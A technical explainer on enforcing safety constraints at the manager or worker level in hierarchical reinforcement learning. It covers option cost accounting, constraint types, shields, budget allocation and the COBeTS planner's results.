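# Safety constraints at the manager or worker level in hierarchical reinforcement learning

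## Two-level policies and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that earn a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides that policy into levels, usually two. A high-level policy, the manager, picks a subgoal or skill, and a low-level policy, the worker, carries it out one time step at a time. Safe reinforcement learning, a separate line of research, trains policies to earn reward while staying within limits on damage, risk or resource use. Combining the two approaches requires deciding which level will enforce the limits.

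Suppose a delivery robot in an office building must stay off the stairs. Its manager picks a waypoint on the floor plan every few seconds, and its worker sets the wheel speeds ten times a second. If the rule is enforced only in the manager, no waypoint lies on a staircase, but the worker could still clip the top step on its way between two permitted waypoints. If the rule is enforced only in the worker, the worker is supposed to stop the wheels at the edge. But a manager trained without the rule may go on issuing waypoints on the far side of the stairwell, so the robot either gets stuck at the edge with its parcel or arrives there too fast to brake. Enforcing the rule at both levels takes more work, and the two versions may be inconsistent.

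### Options, subgoals and the manager's problem

The standard model of a task like this is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the robot, the state might include position, speed and battery charge. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted total reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$.

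*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended this model to skills that last several steps, called options. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a stopping rule $\beta$, where $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends on reaching state $s$. One of the paper's examples is a routine for docking a mobile robot with its battery charger. The robot may start the routine only where the charger is in sight, and the routine ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A single action also counts as an option that always lasts one step.

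Sutton and colleagues showed how this helps a manager in a gridworld of four rooms. When the agent planned with single-cell moves, each round of calculation extended accurate values one cell outward from the goal. They then gave it eight hallway options instead, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two doorways. With the goal in a doorway, planning covered all four rooms in two rounds.

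A manager that chooses among options faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) rather than an MDP, because its choices take varying numbers of steps. Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms an SMDP. Planning is fast because the manager needs to know only the expected reward collected during each option and the joint distribution of where the option ends and how long it takes. But safety information can get lost, because this description omits the states the robot crossed on the way. If an option takes the robot over the stairs and ends in a harmless doorway, the manager's model includes the doorway but nothing about the stairs, unless the designer has added a separate tally of cost for the trip.

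Inspecting the worker requires knowing which option is in progress as well as the state, because an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may call for different actions in the same state. A robot's position at the top of the stairs is therefore not enough to determine whether it is in danger. Sutton and colleagues also describe a manager that compares, at every step, the value of continuing an option with the value of switching, and interrupts the option when switching is better. These values measure expected reward, so if they do not account for the danger of the stairs, the manager will not interrupt an option because of it.

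Subgoal-based hierarchies do not use a fixed list of skills. The idea goes back to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), in which managers set tasks for sub-managers. The sub-managers need not understand the commands at first and learn to maximize their own reward under the current one. Under the paper's principle of "reward hiding", each manager rewards its sub-managers for obeying, whether or not the result serves the level above the manager.

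The modern version for robots comes from Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their manager produces a subgoal $g_t$ every $c$ steps, expressed as a desired change in the state, and the worker's reward is the negative of the distance still to go:

$$r^{\text{worker}}_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert_2$$

The manager receives the environment's reward, summed over the $c$ steps. If the robot's designer adds a penalty for stairs to this reward, only the manager receives the penalty, and the worker still earns its full reward for taking the shortest line to the waypoint. Nachum and colleagues correct the manager's old training data because the same subgoal can produce different behaviour as the worker learns. A waypoint that was harmless earlier in training may therefore send the robot down the stairs later.

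The scheme is still in use. In *S3* (2026), a manager issues a relative subgoal every $c$ steps, and *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) imposes a cost limit on a hierarchy of the same type. Designs differ in when a subgoal expires. In *Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Le, Ngo and colleagues, 2018), the worker pursues a subgoal until a separate component judges that the agent has reached it or a termination signal arrives, so the time between the manager's decisions again varies.

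### Adding a cost

A single reward can mix the value of a delivery with the harm of driving on the stairs, but then the designer has to guess the exchange rate between them. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps them apart. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$, a second signal that counts safety violations or the use of a limited resource, and a limit $d$ on how much of it the agent may incur:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

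For the robot, $c$ could be 1 for every time step on the stairs and 0 otherwise. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car, where the cost is the energy consumed and the limit is the charge left before the next charging station. Many authors discount the cost, which causes problems when actions last many steps.

A limit on the expected total still allows the car in the example to run flat on some trips, as long as it stays within its battery on average. Researchers have therefore replaced the expected total with other measures. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations. Most of the work on hierarchies uses four kinds of constraint, which permit quite different behaviour.

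A limit on expected total cost, the CMDP's own constraint, allows bad episodes as long as good ones make up for them.

A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end. CVaR is the average cost over the worst given fraction of outcomes. With $C$ for the total cost of an episode and $\alpha$ for the fraction, and leaving aside ties, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,C \mid C \ge q_\alpha\,\right]$$

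where $q_\alpha$, the value at risk, is the cost that only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes reach. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the measure turns into the plain average, and as it approaches 0 it closes in on the worst case. Readers of the literature should check the convention, since *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses $\alpha$ for the size of the bad tail, while *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it for everything outside the tail. A CVaR limit still permits violations, and even frequent ones, if none of them adds up to much.

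A chance constraint limits the probability of any violation by requiring $\mathbb{P}(\text{the agent ever enters an unsafe state}) \le \delta$. It does not account for how bad a violation is. An episode with one step on the stairs counts the same as an episode with fifty, so once the robot has touched the stairs, the constraint gives it no reason to leave.

A ban that must hold in every state requires that, with probability 1, no violation occurs at any step, so a low but nonzero average violation rate does not satisfy it.

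Two hypothetical policies for the robot have the same expected cost of 1 but differ widely in how often the robot touches the stairs. Under policy A, the robot avoids the stairs in 95 of 100 deliveries and spends 20 time steps on them in each of the other five. Under policy B, it clips the top step for exactly one time step on every delivery.

| Constraint | Policy A (rare, long violations) | Policy B (constant, brief violations) |
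|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |
| CVaR over the worst 5% at most 5 | Fails (20) | Passes (1) |
| Probability of any violation at most 10% | Passes (5%) | Fails (100%) |
| No violation in any state | Fails | Fails |

The expected-cost limit does not distinguish between the two policies, and the CVaR and chance constraints rank them in opposite order. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a constraint on expected cost is not equivalent to a constraint on the probability of violation, though a suitable choice of cost makes the first imply the second. By Boole's inequality, the chance of ever being on the stairs is at most the expected number of time steps spent there, so keeping that number below 0.05 keeps the chance of a violation below 5%. The reverse does not hold, since policy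 A has a 5% chance of a violation but an expected count of 1. Constraining the expected count instead of the probability is therefore safe, but it rules out policies that the chance constraint would accept.

The choice of constraint also affects when an agent is safe. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for limits on accumulated cost usually aim at safety once training has converged, while algorithms for every-step constraints typically try to guarantee it during training too. The stricter every-step constraints tend to reduce reward. Wachi and colleagues also connect the two types by proving that the total cost stays within $d$ in every episode exactly when each step costs no more than the remaining budget. A policy must observe the remaining budget to follow this rule, so a hierarchical design has to settle which level tracks it.

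### Three ways to enforce a constraint

A Lagrange multiplier turns the constraint into a price. The agent trains on $r - \lambda c$ instead of $r$, and after each batch of experience the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ by a rule such as

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the measured average cost and $\eta$ a step size. While the robot spends too long on the stairs, the price of each stair step rises, until the time saved by the shortcut no longer pays for it. When the robot is well within the limit the price falls. The method suits the CMDP because expected reward and expected cost add up in the same way, so an ordinary learning algorithm can handle the combined signal. Its weakness is that the price responds to violations that have already happened. Mestres and colleagues observe that methods of this type generally do not guarantee the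 constraint throughout learning, and in the catalogue by Wachi and colleagues the widely used deep-learning versions, such as PPO-Lagrangian, carry no theoretical safety guarantee even after convergence. Several other algorithms for the same problem do. In a hierarchy, the designer must also decide whose reward the price enters. A worker paid only by distance never feels it.

A shield uses safety knowledge to block an agent's unsafe choices, replace them or make them less likely. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and overwrites it if necessary. Their example is a delivery drone flying among buildings in a gusty wind. The shield's designer starts with the states in which the drone has crashed and works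 backward, adding every state from which the wind could force a crash whatever the drone does. The shield then permits only actions that keep the drone out of this set of states. If the model of the drone and wind is correct, the drone never crashes, during training or afterwards.

Where no action is free of risk, a probabilistic shield can permit an action if some continuation keeps the chance of a crash within a set number of steps below a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that takes the same small risk at every step ends up over the threshold, because each decision is judged by how careful the agent could be from then on. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) presents a method that extends the state and restricts the available actions so that a formal guarantee holds in training and at test time, provided the designer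 knows the safety-relevant dynamics. Softer shields keep every action available but make riskier ones less likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) describes one that multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Such a shield can miss later dangers if it looks only one step ahead. For example, a car that accelerates toward a green light is safe at that moment but may be unable to stop when the light turns red.

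Action filters do a similar job for continuous commands such as wheel speeds or joint torques, where nobody can list all the safe choices. The filter takes the command the policy proposes and passes on the closest command that meets the safety condition. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula for how far the system is from the edge of its safe set, and require that this margin never shrink too fast. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "shield" for a mechanism of this sort, which checks and adjusts a robot's actions against a specification, so the two terms overlap. Mestres and colleagues grant that filters can guarantee the safety of the running system, but object that they leave the policy's optimization problem unconstrained. The policy may therefore keep proposing unsafe commands that the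 filter has to correct.

A designer can attach a multiplier to the manager's reward, the worker's reward or both, and can shield the choice of options as well as actions. An ordinary action filter belongs at the worker level, since only the worker sends commands to the motors.

### Two questions about placement

A constraint on the manager restricts the workers only indirectly, because the manager controls the robot only through its choice of waypoints or options. Its information about what happens between them is only as accurate as the cost figures it receives. Forbidding waypoints on the stairs, for example, constrains the endpoints of each leg but not the path between them. To constrain the path, the manager needs a cost estimate for each leg that stays accurate for the workers' current behavior, and a safe alternative to choose when that estimate is too high.

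A hierarchical policy as a whole can exceed a safety limit that every worker meets. Suppose that each leg of a delivery has an independent 2% chance of touching the stairs, and that each worker's limit is 2%. Over ten legs, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. The manager decides how many legs there are, where each one starts, how fast the robot is moving when it begins, and which target the worker must try to reach.

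## Counting the cost of actions that last many steps

A manager can avoid a dangerous option only if the cost recorded for that option includes the costs of all its steps. In an ordinary CMDP, each decision lasts one step and incurs one cost, so the accounting is simple. A manager's decision may last anywhere from a few steps to hundreds, and any of those steps may incur a cost. The designer has to combine these costs into one figure per option, so that the total across successive options can be compared with the original limit.

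### The manager's cost function

An option's cost is the expected discounted sum of the step costs from the moment it starts until it stops. For an option $o$ that starts in state $s$ and lasts $\tau$ steps, it is

$$\bar{c}(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^{i}\, c(s_i,a_i)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ o\Big]$$

The expectation averages over all the paths the worker might take, short and long.

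Whatever comes after the option has to count too. Seen from the manager's decision, the first step of the next option carries a weight of $\gamma^{\tau}$, the step after that $\gamma^{\tau+1}$, and so on. Taking the common factor $\gamma^{\tau}$ out of these terms leaves the total cost as counted from the state where the option stopped. The result is a Bellman equation, which expresses a long-run total as the part that arises now plus the total from the next state onward:

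$$Q_c(s,o) = \bar{c}(s,o) + \sum_{s',\tau}\gamma^{\tau}\,P(s',\tau\mid s,o)\sum_{o'}\mu(o'\mid s')\,Q_c(s',o')$$

Here $P(s',\tau\mid s,o)$ is the probability that the option stops in state $s'$ after exactly $\tau$ steps, and $\mu$ is the manager's policy. *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents* (Pereira and Engel, 2015) gives the same equation for reward, with a maximum over the next options. The cost version replaces the maximum with an average under $\mu$, because the limit applies to the options the manager will actually choose. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) uses this calculation in a planner for robots that cannot observe their own state exactly. The planner simulates an option step by step and adds up the discounted costs. When the option ends, the planner multiplies the estimated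 cost of the rest of the plan by $\gamma^{\tau}$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an option that costs 0, 1 and 1 over its three steps has a discounted cost of $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$. The next option begins with a cost of 1, three steps after the first decision, which adds $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and brings the total to 2.439. A programmer who reuses code written for one-step actions may instead discount once per decision, so that the next option's cost adds 0.9 and the total is 2.61. Without discounting, the total is 3. If the limit on discounted cost is 2.5, the manager should accept this plan, but it would reject the plan if it used either of the other totals.

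Discounting once per decision also makes the total depend on how the manager divides the trip. If the robot covers the same four steps with a one-step option followed by a three-step option, the faulty rule gives $0 + 0.9\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.439$ instead of 2.61. Each extra decision before a danger reduces the danger's recorded cost by another tenth, even if the robot arrives no later. A manager that trains on this figure can therefore lower its recorded cost by splitting the approach to the stairs into more options.

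Discounting by the average duration is a subtler mistake. Suppose an option takes either one step or five, with equal probability. The correct average weight on later costs is $(0.9 + 0.9^5)/2 \approx 0.745$, but $0.9$ raised to the average duration of three gives 0.729, so the shortcut understates those costs. The error grows if the danger depends on how long the option took. If only the quick runs end in dangerous states, the shortcut understates later costs by more, and if only the slow runs do, it overstates them. The equation therefore uses the joint probability of duration and end state. Some designs avoid the problem by fixing the duration. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-robot system in which every subgoal lasts the same number of steps, so the manager can use the constant $\gamma^{\tau}$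 as its own discount factor.

The undiscounted total of 3 is correct when the limit concerns a physical quantity, such as battery charge or the number of steps on the stairs. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a violation 50 steps away has a weight of about 0.005, so a discounted limit hardly restricts it. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, for example, limits the sum of costs over a whole episode, although the manager acts only every $k$ steps. For a limit of this kind, the designer can set $\gamma = 1$ in the cost equation while still discounting rewards. Durations then drop out of the equation and option costs add up, provided that episodes end.

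### Where the tally goes wrong

A manager that reads the cost signal only when it makes a decision misses any costs incurred between decisions, such as when a robot crosses stairs between two doorways. The easiest remedy is for the worker's control loop to add up the costs while the option runs. If nobody can measure the state between decisions, the designer needs a safety margin instead.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, derive such a margin for hospital treatment, where a patient may deteriorate between two visits by a doctor. Each option consists of a treatment rule and the time until the next visit, and the number of visits is at most $K$. The patient must stay in a safe region, defined by $g(x) \le 0$, throughout the treatment with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem replaces this continuous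 requirement with a stricter check at each visit:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(g(x_k) + L_g\,D_k \le 0\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{\delta}{2K}$$

$D_k$ bounds how far the patient's state can move before the next visit, and $L_g$ bounds how much $g$ can change per unit of movement. The factor is $2K$ because, for each of the $K$ options, the check may fail or random disturbances may exceed what $D_k$ allows for. With eight visits and a permitted risk of 5%, each check must hold with a probability of about 99.7%. $D_k$ can grow exponentially with the time between visits, so a long option must start well inside the safe region.

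The theorem assumes that $g$ changes at a bounded rate, that the accumulated disturbance has a finite moment, and that a growth bound of this form exists for every option. Designers rarely know the growth bound, so Wang and colleagues propose estimating it from logged data on how far patients' states moved between visits. This brings back part of the original problem, because a patient who worsens and recovers between two visits shows little net movement. Their experiments used a constant margin because a varying one made training unstable.

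The tests used a simulator fitted to one sepsis patient, with $K = 8$. A constrained learning algorithm that also chose the timing of visits kept all test runs safe, while the same algorithm with equally spaced visits kept 0.6% safe. An unconstrained algorithm that chose its own timing kept 25.8% safe. These comparisons vary the timing and the learning algorithm but not the margin, so they do not measure how much safety the stricter check adds.

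Averaging causes a different error. Suppose the robot alternates between a one-step option that checks its map, at no cost, and a ten-step crossing that spends five steps on the stairs. It spends 5 of every 11 steps on the stairs, a rate of 0.45. A manager that averages the two options' own rates, 0 and 0.5, gets 0.25 and wrongly concludes that the robot meets a limit of 0.3. Averaging cost per decision gives 2.5, which the manager could reduce to 1.67 by checking the map twice before each crossing, even though the true rate would only fall to 0.42. Dividing total cost by total time avoids both problems, but the rate can still be hard to estimate. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) warns that rare outliers can dominate an existing update rule for such rates, and that shifts in rewards or durations can distort it.

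The end of an episode may cut an option short. If time runs out after two steps of the option that costs 0, 1 and 1, the recorded discounted cost is 0.9 instead of 1.71. A manager that mixes such records with complete ones will underestimate the option's cost. The planner by Jamgochian and colleagues can also miss costs, because it stops simulating an option at a fixed search depth and counts no cost beyond it. No cost is missing if the task itself ends at the cutoff. If the episode ends only because of a time limit, the manager should add an estimate of the remaining cost or include the time left in its state. The manager in Wang and colleagues takes the second approach. It observes the elapsed time and the number of decisions so far, so it can assign the same option different costs early and late in an episode.

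Some environments, such as the city simulator used by Ascari and colleagues, end the episode at the first violation. An option in these environments can therefore have at most one recorded violation, even if it would cause several on a robot that keeps going after the first.

A sum can also hide a severe peak. Let $c$ measure the force of contact with a wall. An option that scrapes along the wall for ten steps at force 1 has the same undiscounted cost, 10, as an option that hits the wall once, at force 10, on its tenth step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the blow has a lower discounted cost than the scrape, 3.87 against 6.51. Squaring the force before summing would distinguish them, with undiscounted totals of 10 for the scrape and 100 for the blow. Alternatively, the designer can track the largest step cost separately and limit it.

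Cost estimates become outdated while the worker keeps learning. Suppose the worker's trips used to cost 0.2 on average, and it then discovers a shortcut over the stairs that costs 1.5. If the manager moves its estimate 1% of the way toward each new result, the estimate after 50 trips is still only about 0.71, and it takes 96 trips to exceed a limit of 1. The option's duration and end state may also have changed, so both terms of the Bellman equation can be out of date. Changes in the manager do not make the estimate for a single option outdated. Ascari and colleagues point out that an option's safety does not depend on the policy that selects it, so they can train their estimator on data from any manager. However, their workers are fixed in advance. If a worker were still learning, data from its earlier versions would not be interchangeable with data from its current one.

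### Which constraints add up over options

A limit on expected total cost fits the Bellman equation directly because expected costs add up over successive options. The manager needs one expected cost for each state and option, plus the option's duration if the limit applies to discounted cost.

A ban on violations in every state can also, in principle, be written as a limit on expected total cost. If costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. But no finite sample of trips can show that an expected cost is zero, and a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising after each rare violation. Methods for such bans therefore use sets of permitted choices. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) identifies safe states and safe actions by working backward from the end of the episode. Applied to options, the rule would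 permit an option only if every state it might pass through is safe and every state where it might stop offers another permitted option.

Probabilities of violation do not add up in the same way. As with the ten legs of the delivery, the chance of getting through safely is a product, and Ascari and colleagues define the safety of an option as the expected product of its step-by-step safety probabilities. It satisfies a recursion of its own:

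$$p(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[p(s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,p(s',o)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p(s,a)$ is the probability that a single action is safe, and $\beta_o$ is the option's stopping rule. Unless the option stops, the recursion multiplies $p(s,a)$ by the probability that the remaining steps are safe. It has no discount factor $\gamma$, so a violation late in the option counts as much as an early one. The definition assumes that the safety of each step is independent of the others once the path is known. If no option lasts more than $N$ steps, the recursion has a unique solution, and applying it repeatedly reaches that solution in at most $N$ rounds.

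In that work, a shielded manager that used these estimates committed 83% fewer violations during training on a large map than a manager with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. The reduction was 80% on a smaller map with random slips. These figures are for estimates learned during training; estimates learned beforehand did better. However, the shielded manager also starts with a hand-written program of safety rules and noise-free sensors, which the other manager lacks.

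The recursion covers one option. For the whole episode, a designer can turn the chance constraint back into a sum by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to any later ones. This requires adding one bit to the state to record whether a violation has already happened. The expected undiscounted total cost then equals the probability of any violation. If a violation ends the episode, the extra bit is unnecessary.

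CVaR needs more than each option's expected cost, because options with the same expected cost can have very different worst cases. The manager must know each option's cost distribution, which it can combine with others by convolution, and its later choices may have to depend on the cost so far. A strict budget for every episode also requires the manager to track the remaining budget from one option to the next. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, a 2020 paper, gives an example with a budget of 0.5 in which the best action in a state depends on how much of the budget is left, so no rule based on the state alone is good enough.

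### Theory of constrained SMDPs

Research on SMDPs with cost limits is older than the options framework. Beutler and Ross (1986), in *Time-average optimal constrained semi-Markov decision processes*, maximized average reward per unit of time under a limit on average cost per unit of time. According to the summary in *Constrained Optimality for First Passage Criteria in Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2012), they assumed a finite set of states and used a Lagrange multiplier to reduce the problem to an unconstrained one. They proved that some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, and only between two actions. Under such a policy, the delivery robot's manager might choose randomly between the stairs and a detour at one junction, with probabilities that bring the average cost up to the limit, and make a fixed choice in each other state.

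*Constrained Semi-Markov decision processes with average rewards* (1994) compares two definitions of the average for problems with finitely many states and actions. One is the expected reward or cost per unit of time as the time horizon grows. The other is the expected total over the first $n$ decisions divided by their expected total duration. Under each definition, some optimal policy picks one stationary policy (a policy that depends only on the current state) at random at the start and keeps to it, and linear programming can find optimal policies. The optimal policies of this kind may differ between the two definitions. But if every stationary policy settles into a single long-run pattern regardless of the starting state, some policy with randomized choices is optimal under both. *Semi-Markov decision processes* (2007) imposes a stronger requirement, that the average cost stay within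 the limit on every run, and constructs nearly optimal stationary policies for it under certain conditions.

These results describe the best policy for a known SMDP. A learning agent has to find that policy by trial and error, and recent guarantees for such learning mostly concern one-step actions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the regret, the total reward lost during learning relative to the best policy that meets the constraint. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $n$ episodes, the bound's leading term is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3n}$, and other terms depend on the algorithm's settings. If those settings keep the other terms small, the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers limits on long-run averages, but assumes a simulator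 that the learner can query at any state and action.

*A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (2024) gives a guarantee for learning both levels, but without a cost constraint. Its algorithm trains the levels in scheduled phases, and its regret bound has one term for the manager and one for the workers, both growing with the square root of the number of episodes. Wang and colleagues come closest to combining options, learning and a safety constraint. They show that if a policy learned from logged treatments passes the safety check on the logged data by some margin, then with high probability it is nearly optimal and within the constraint. Their result requires accurate weights to correct for differences between the logged treatments and the new policy, and it does not bound the violations of an agent that learns by acting.

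Bounds for one-step actions may carry over to a manager with fixed options, since its problem is then a fixed SMDP. They do not carry over directly when the workers are also learning, because the proofs assume that costs and transition probabilities stay the same from episode to episode, and every change in a worker changes both for the manager.

A manager can meet a limit on expected cost from the start of an episode and still reach a doorway from which the expected cost is far too high. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected remaining cost to stay below a limit after every history that can occur, where the limit depends on the current state. In their example, an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability and then passes through a shared third state, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit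 is 0 for one starting state and 1 for the other. A policy that depends only on the current state must never take the costly action, so it earns nothing. A policy that remembers the starting state can take the action when the episode started in the state with limit 1, for an expected reward of $\gamma/2$.

A manager may call the worker for a shared corridor from two rooms with different cost limits. Unless the worker receives some information about where the trip began, it has to stay within the stricter limit every time.

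Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy based on the current state alone is NP-hard. If the policy can also use history, their algorithm finds one in polynomial time that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\delta$. The algorithm stores a pair of targets for the future reward and cost in place of the history, and updates them after every step. The result assumes a known model with finitely many states and one-step actions, so extending it to options would require an update that accounts for their duration.

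## Dividing one cost budget among successive workers

Even with an accurate cost for every option, the manager must decide how much of the overall limit each worker may use. Suppose a delivery has four legs and a total cost limit of 25, and the designer trains each worker to keep its cost under 10. All four workers can meet that requirement while the delivery costs close to 40. An equal split of 6.25 per leg would respect the limit, but it would also rule out a delivery whose legs cost 10, 4, 4 and 4, even though the total is only 22.

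When a robot's trip is divided into legs with fixed endpoints, the fastest way to cover one leg does not depend on how the robot covers the others unless the legs share a cost limit. Suppose the first leg takes 60 seconds by the safe route and 20 by a shortcut, while the second takes 30 seconds by the safe route and 25 by a shortcut. Each shortcut has a cost of 10. With a total limit of 10, the robot should take the first shortcut, which gives a trip of 50 seconds, compared with 85 if it takes the second. An equal split gives each leg's worker a limit of 5, which is too low for either shortcut, so the trip takes 90 seconds.

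A shared price on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, can sometimes replace the split. The first shortcut saves 4 seconds per unit of cost and the second saves half a second. If both workers treat a unit of cost as equal to 1 second, each can plan alone, and only the first will take its shortcut. A shared price works less well for all-or-nothing choices. If each shortcut saved 40 seconds, both workers would take theirs at any price below 4 seconds per unit, for a total cost of 20, and neither would at any price above 4.

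### Passing on what is left

Constrained Options Belief Tree Search (COBeTS), the planner by Jamgochian and colleagues, does not set shares in advance. It gives each option the whole budget that earlier options have left. It plans from a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states the robot might be in. At each decision it simulates sequences of options, then picks the option with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the budget $\hat{c}$. After every step of that option, it updates the budget:

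$$\hat{c} \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat{c} - C(b,a)}{\gamma}\Big)$$

Here $C(b,a)$ is the expected cost of action $a$ under the current belief. Dividing by $\gamma$ converts the remaining budget to its value at the next step, where it covers more cost because later costs are discounted. For an option with step costs of 0, 1 and 1, a starting budget of 3 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the budget becomes 3.33, then 2.59, then 1.77. Calculating it over the whole option gives the same result, since the discounted cost is 1.71, which leaves 1.29 of the original 3, and $1.29/0.9^3$ is 1.77.

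Jamgochian and colleagues define feasibility at three levels. Let $o_e$ be the option chosen at decision $e$, $t_e$ its starting time, $\hat{c}_e$ the budget assigned to it, and $C_{e-1}$ the discounted cost so far. The option is locally feasible if its expected cost fits its assigned budget:

$$Q_C(b_e,o_e) \le \hat{c}_e$$

It is one-step globally feasible if the cost so far plus its own expected cost, discounted back to the start, fits the original budget:

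$$C_{e-1} + \gamma^{t_e}\,Q_C(b_e,o_e) \le \hat{c}$$

A whole policy is globally feasible if its expected total cost from the start is at most $\hat{c}$. COBeTS assigns each option the budget $\hat{c}_e = (\hat{c} - C_{e-1})/\gamma^{t_e}$, provided this is not negative. Multiplying the local feasibility inequality by $\gamma^{t_e}$ and adding $C_{e-1}$ gives the inequality for one-step global feasibility, so the first condition implies the second. Jamgochian and colleagues conclude that if every option is locally feasible for the budget it receives, the whole plan stays within the limit, however early the search stops.

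The result depends on what $Q_C$ includes. The formal definition covers the cost of the option and everything after it. The informal description in the same paper requires only that an option keep to its budget while it is in control, which is not enough when budgets are met on average. Suppose the budget is 3, without discounting, and the first option costs 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. If it costs 6, the next option must cost nothing, but if it costs 0, the next option may spend the full 3. The expected total is then $3 + 0.5 \times 3 = 4.5$, which exceeds the budget. The guarantee therefore needs either options that stay within budget on every run or cost estimates that include the rest of the plan.

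The experiments used four simulated problems with hand-written options:

- In LightDark, a robot on a line is unsure of its position and can locate itself better near a light at 10, but each step above 12 costs 1. Its initial position estimate has a mean of 2, so an immediate jump of 10 gives it an even chance of landing in the forbidden region. One of the options for locating itself takes this uncertainty into account.
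- In Spillpoint, an operator injects carbon dioxide into a reservoir of unknown shape and must avoid leaks.
- In Bumper Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner must find its way to a goal around a forbidden region, and it senses only collisions with walls.
- Lidar Roomba replaces the collision sensor with a noisy distance sensor.

The two baselines, CPFT-DPW and CPOMCPOW, search over single actions instead of options. Each cell gives the average discounted reward, then the average discounted cost.

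| Problem (cost limit) | COBeTS | CPFT-DPW | CPOMCPOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark (0.1) | 68.6; 0.027 | 5.9; 0 | −9.2; 0.032 |
| Spillpoint (0.000001) | 3.40; 0 | 1.50; 0 | 1.51; 0.00001 |
| Bumper Roomba (0.1) | 5.73; 0.038 | −4.76; 0.036 | −3.76; 0 |
| Lidar Roomba (0.1) | 5.23; 0.020 | −4.57; 0 | −4.55; 0 |

COBeTS earned far higher rewards, but the baselines also stayed within the cost limit in seven of their eight tests. In the Roomba problems, they stayed safe by wandering, because they could not search far enough ahead to find the goal. The one violation, in Spillpoint, is an average over only ten simulations, with an error margin almost as large as the average. These results support the claim that options make planning easier more strongly than the claim that budget tracking makes it safer.

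A separate LightDark test is more relevant to the guarantee. Jamgochian and colleagues restricted COBeTS to three options, all feasible from the initial belief, and varied the amount of search. COBeTS met the limit even with few simulated plans, whereas CPFT-DPW needed many more.

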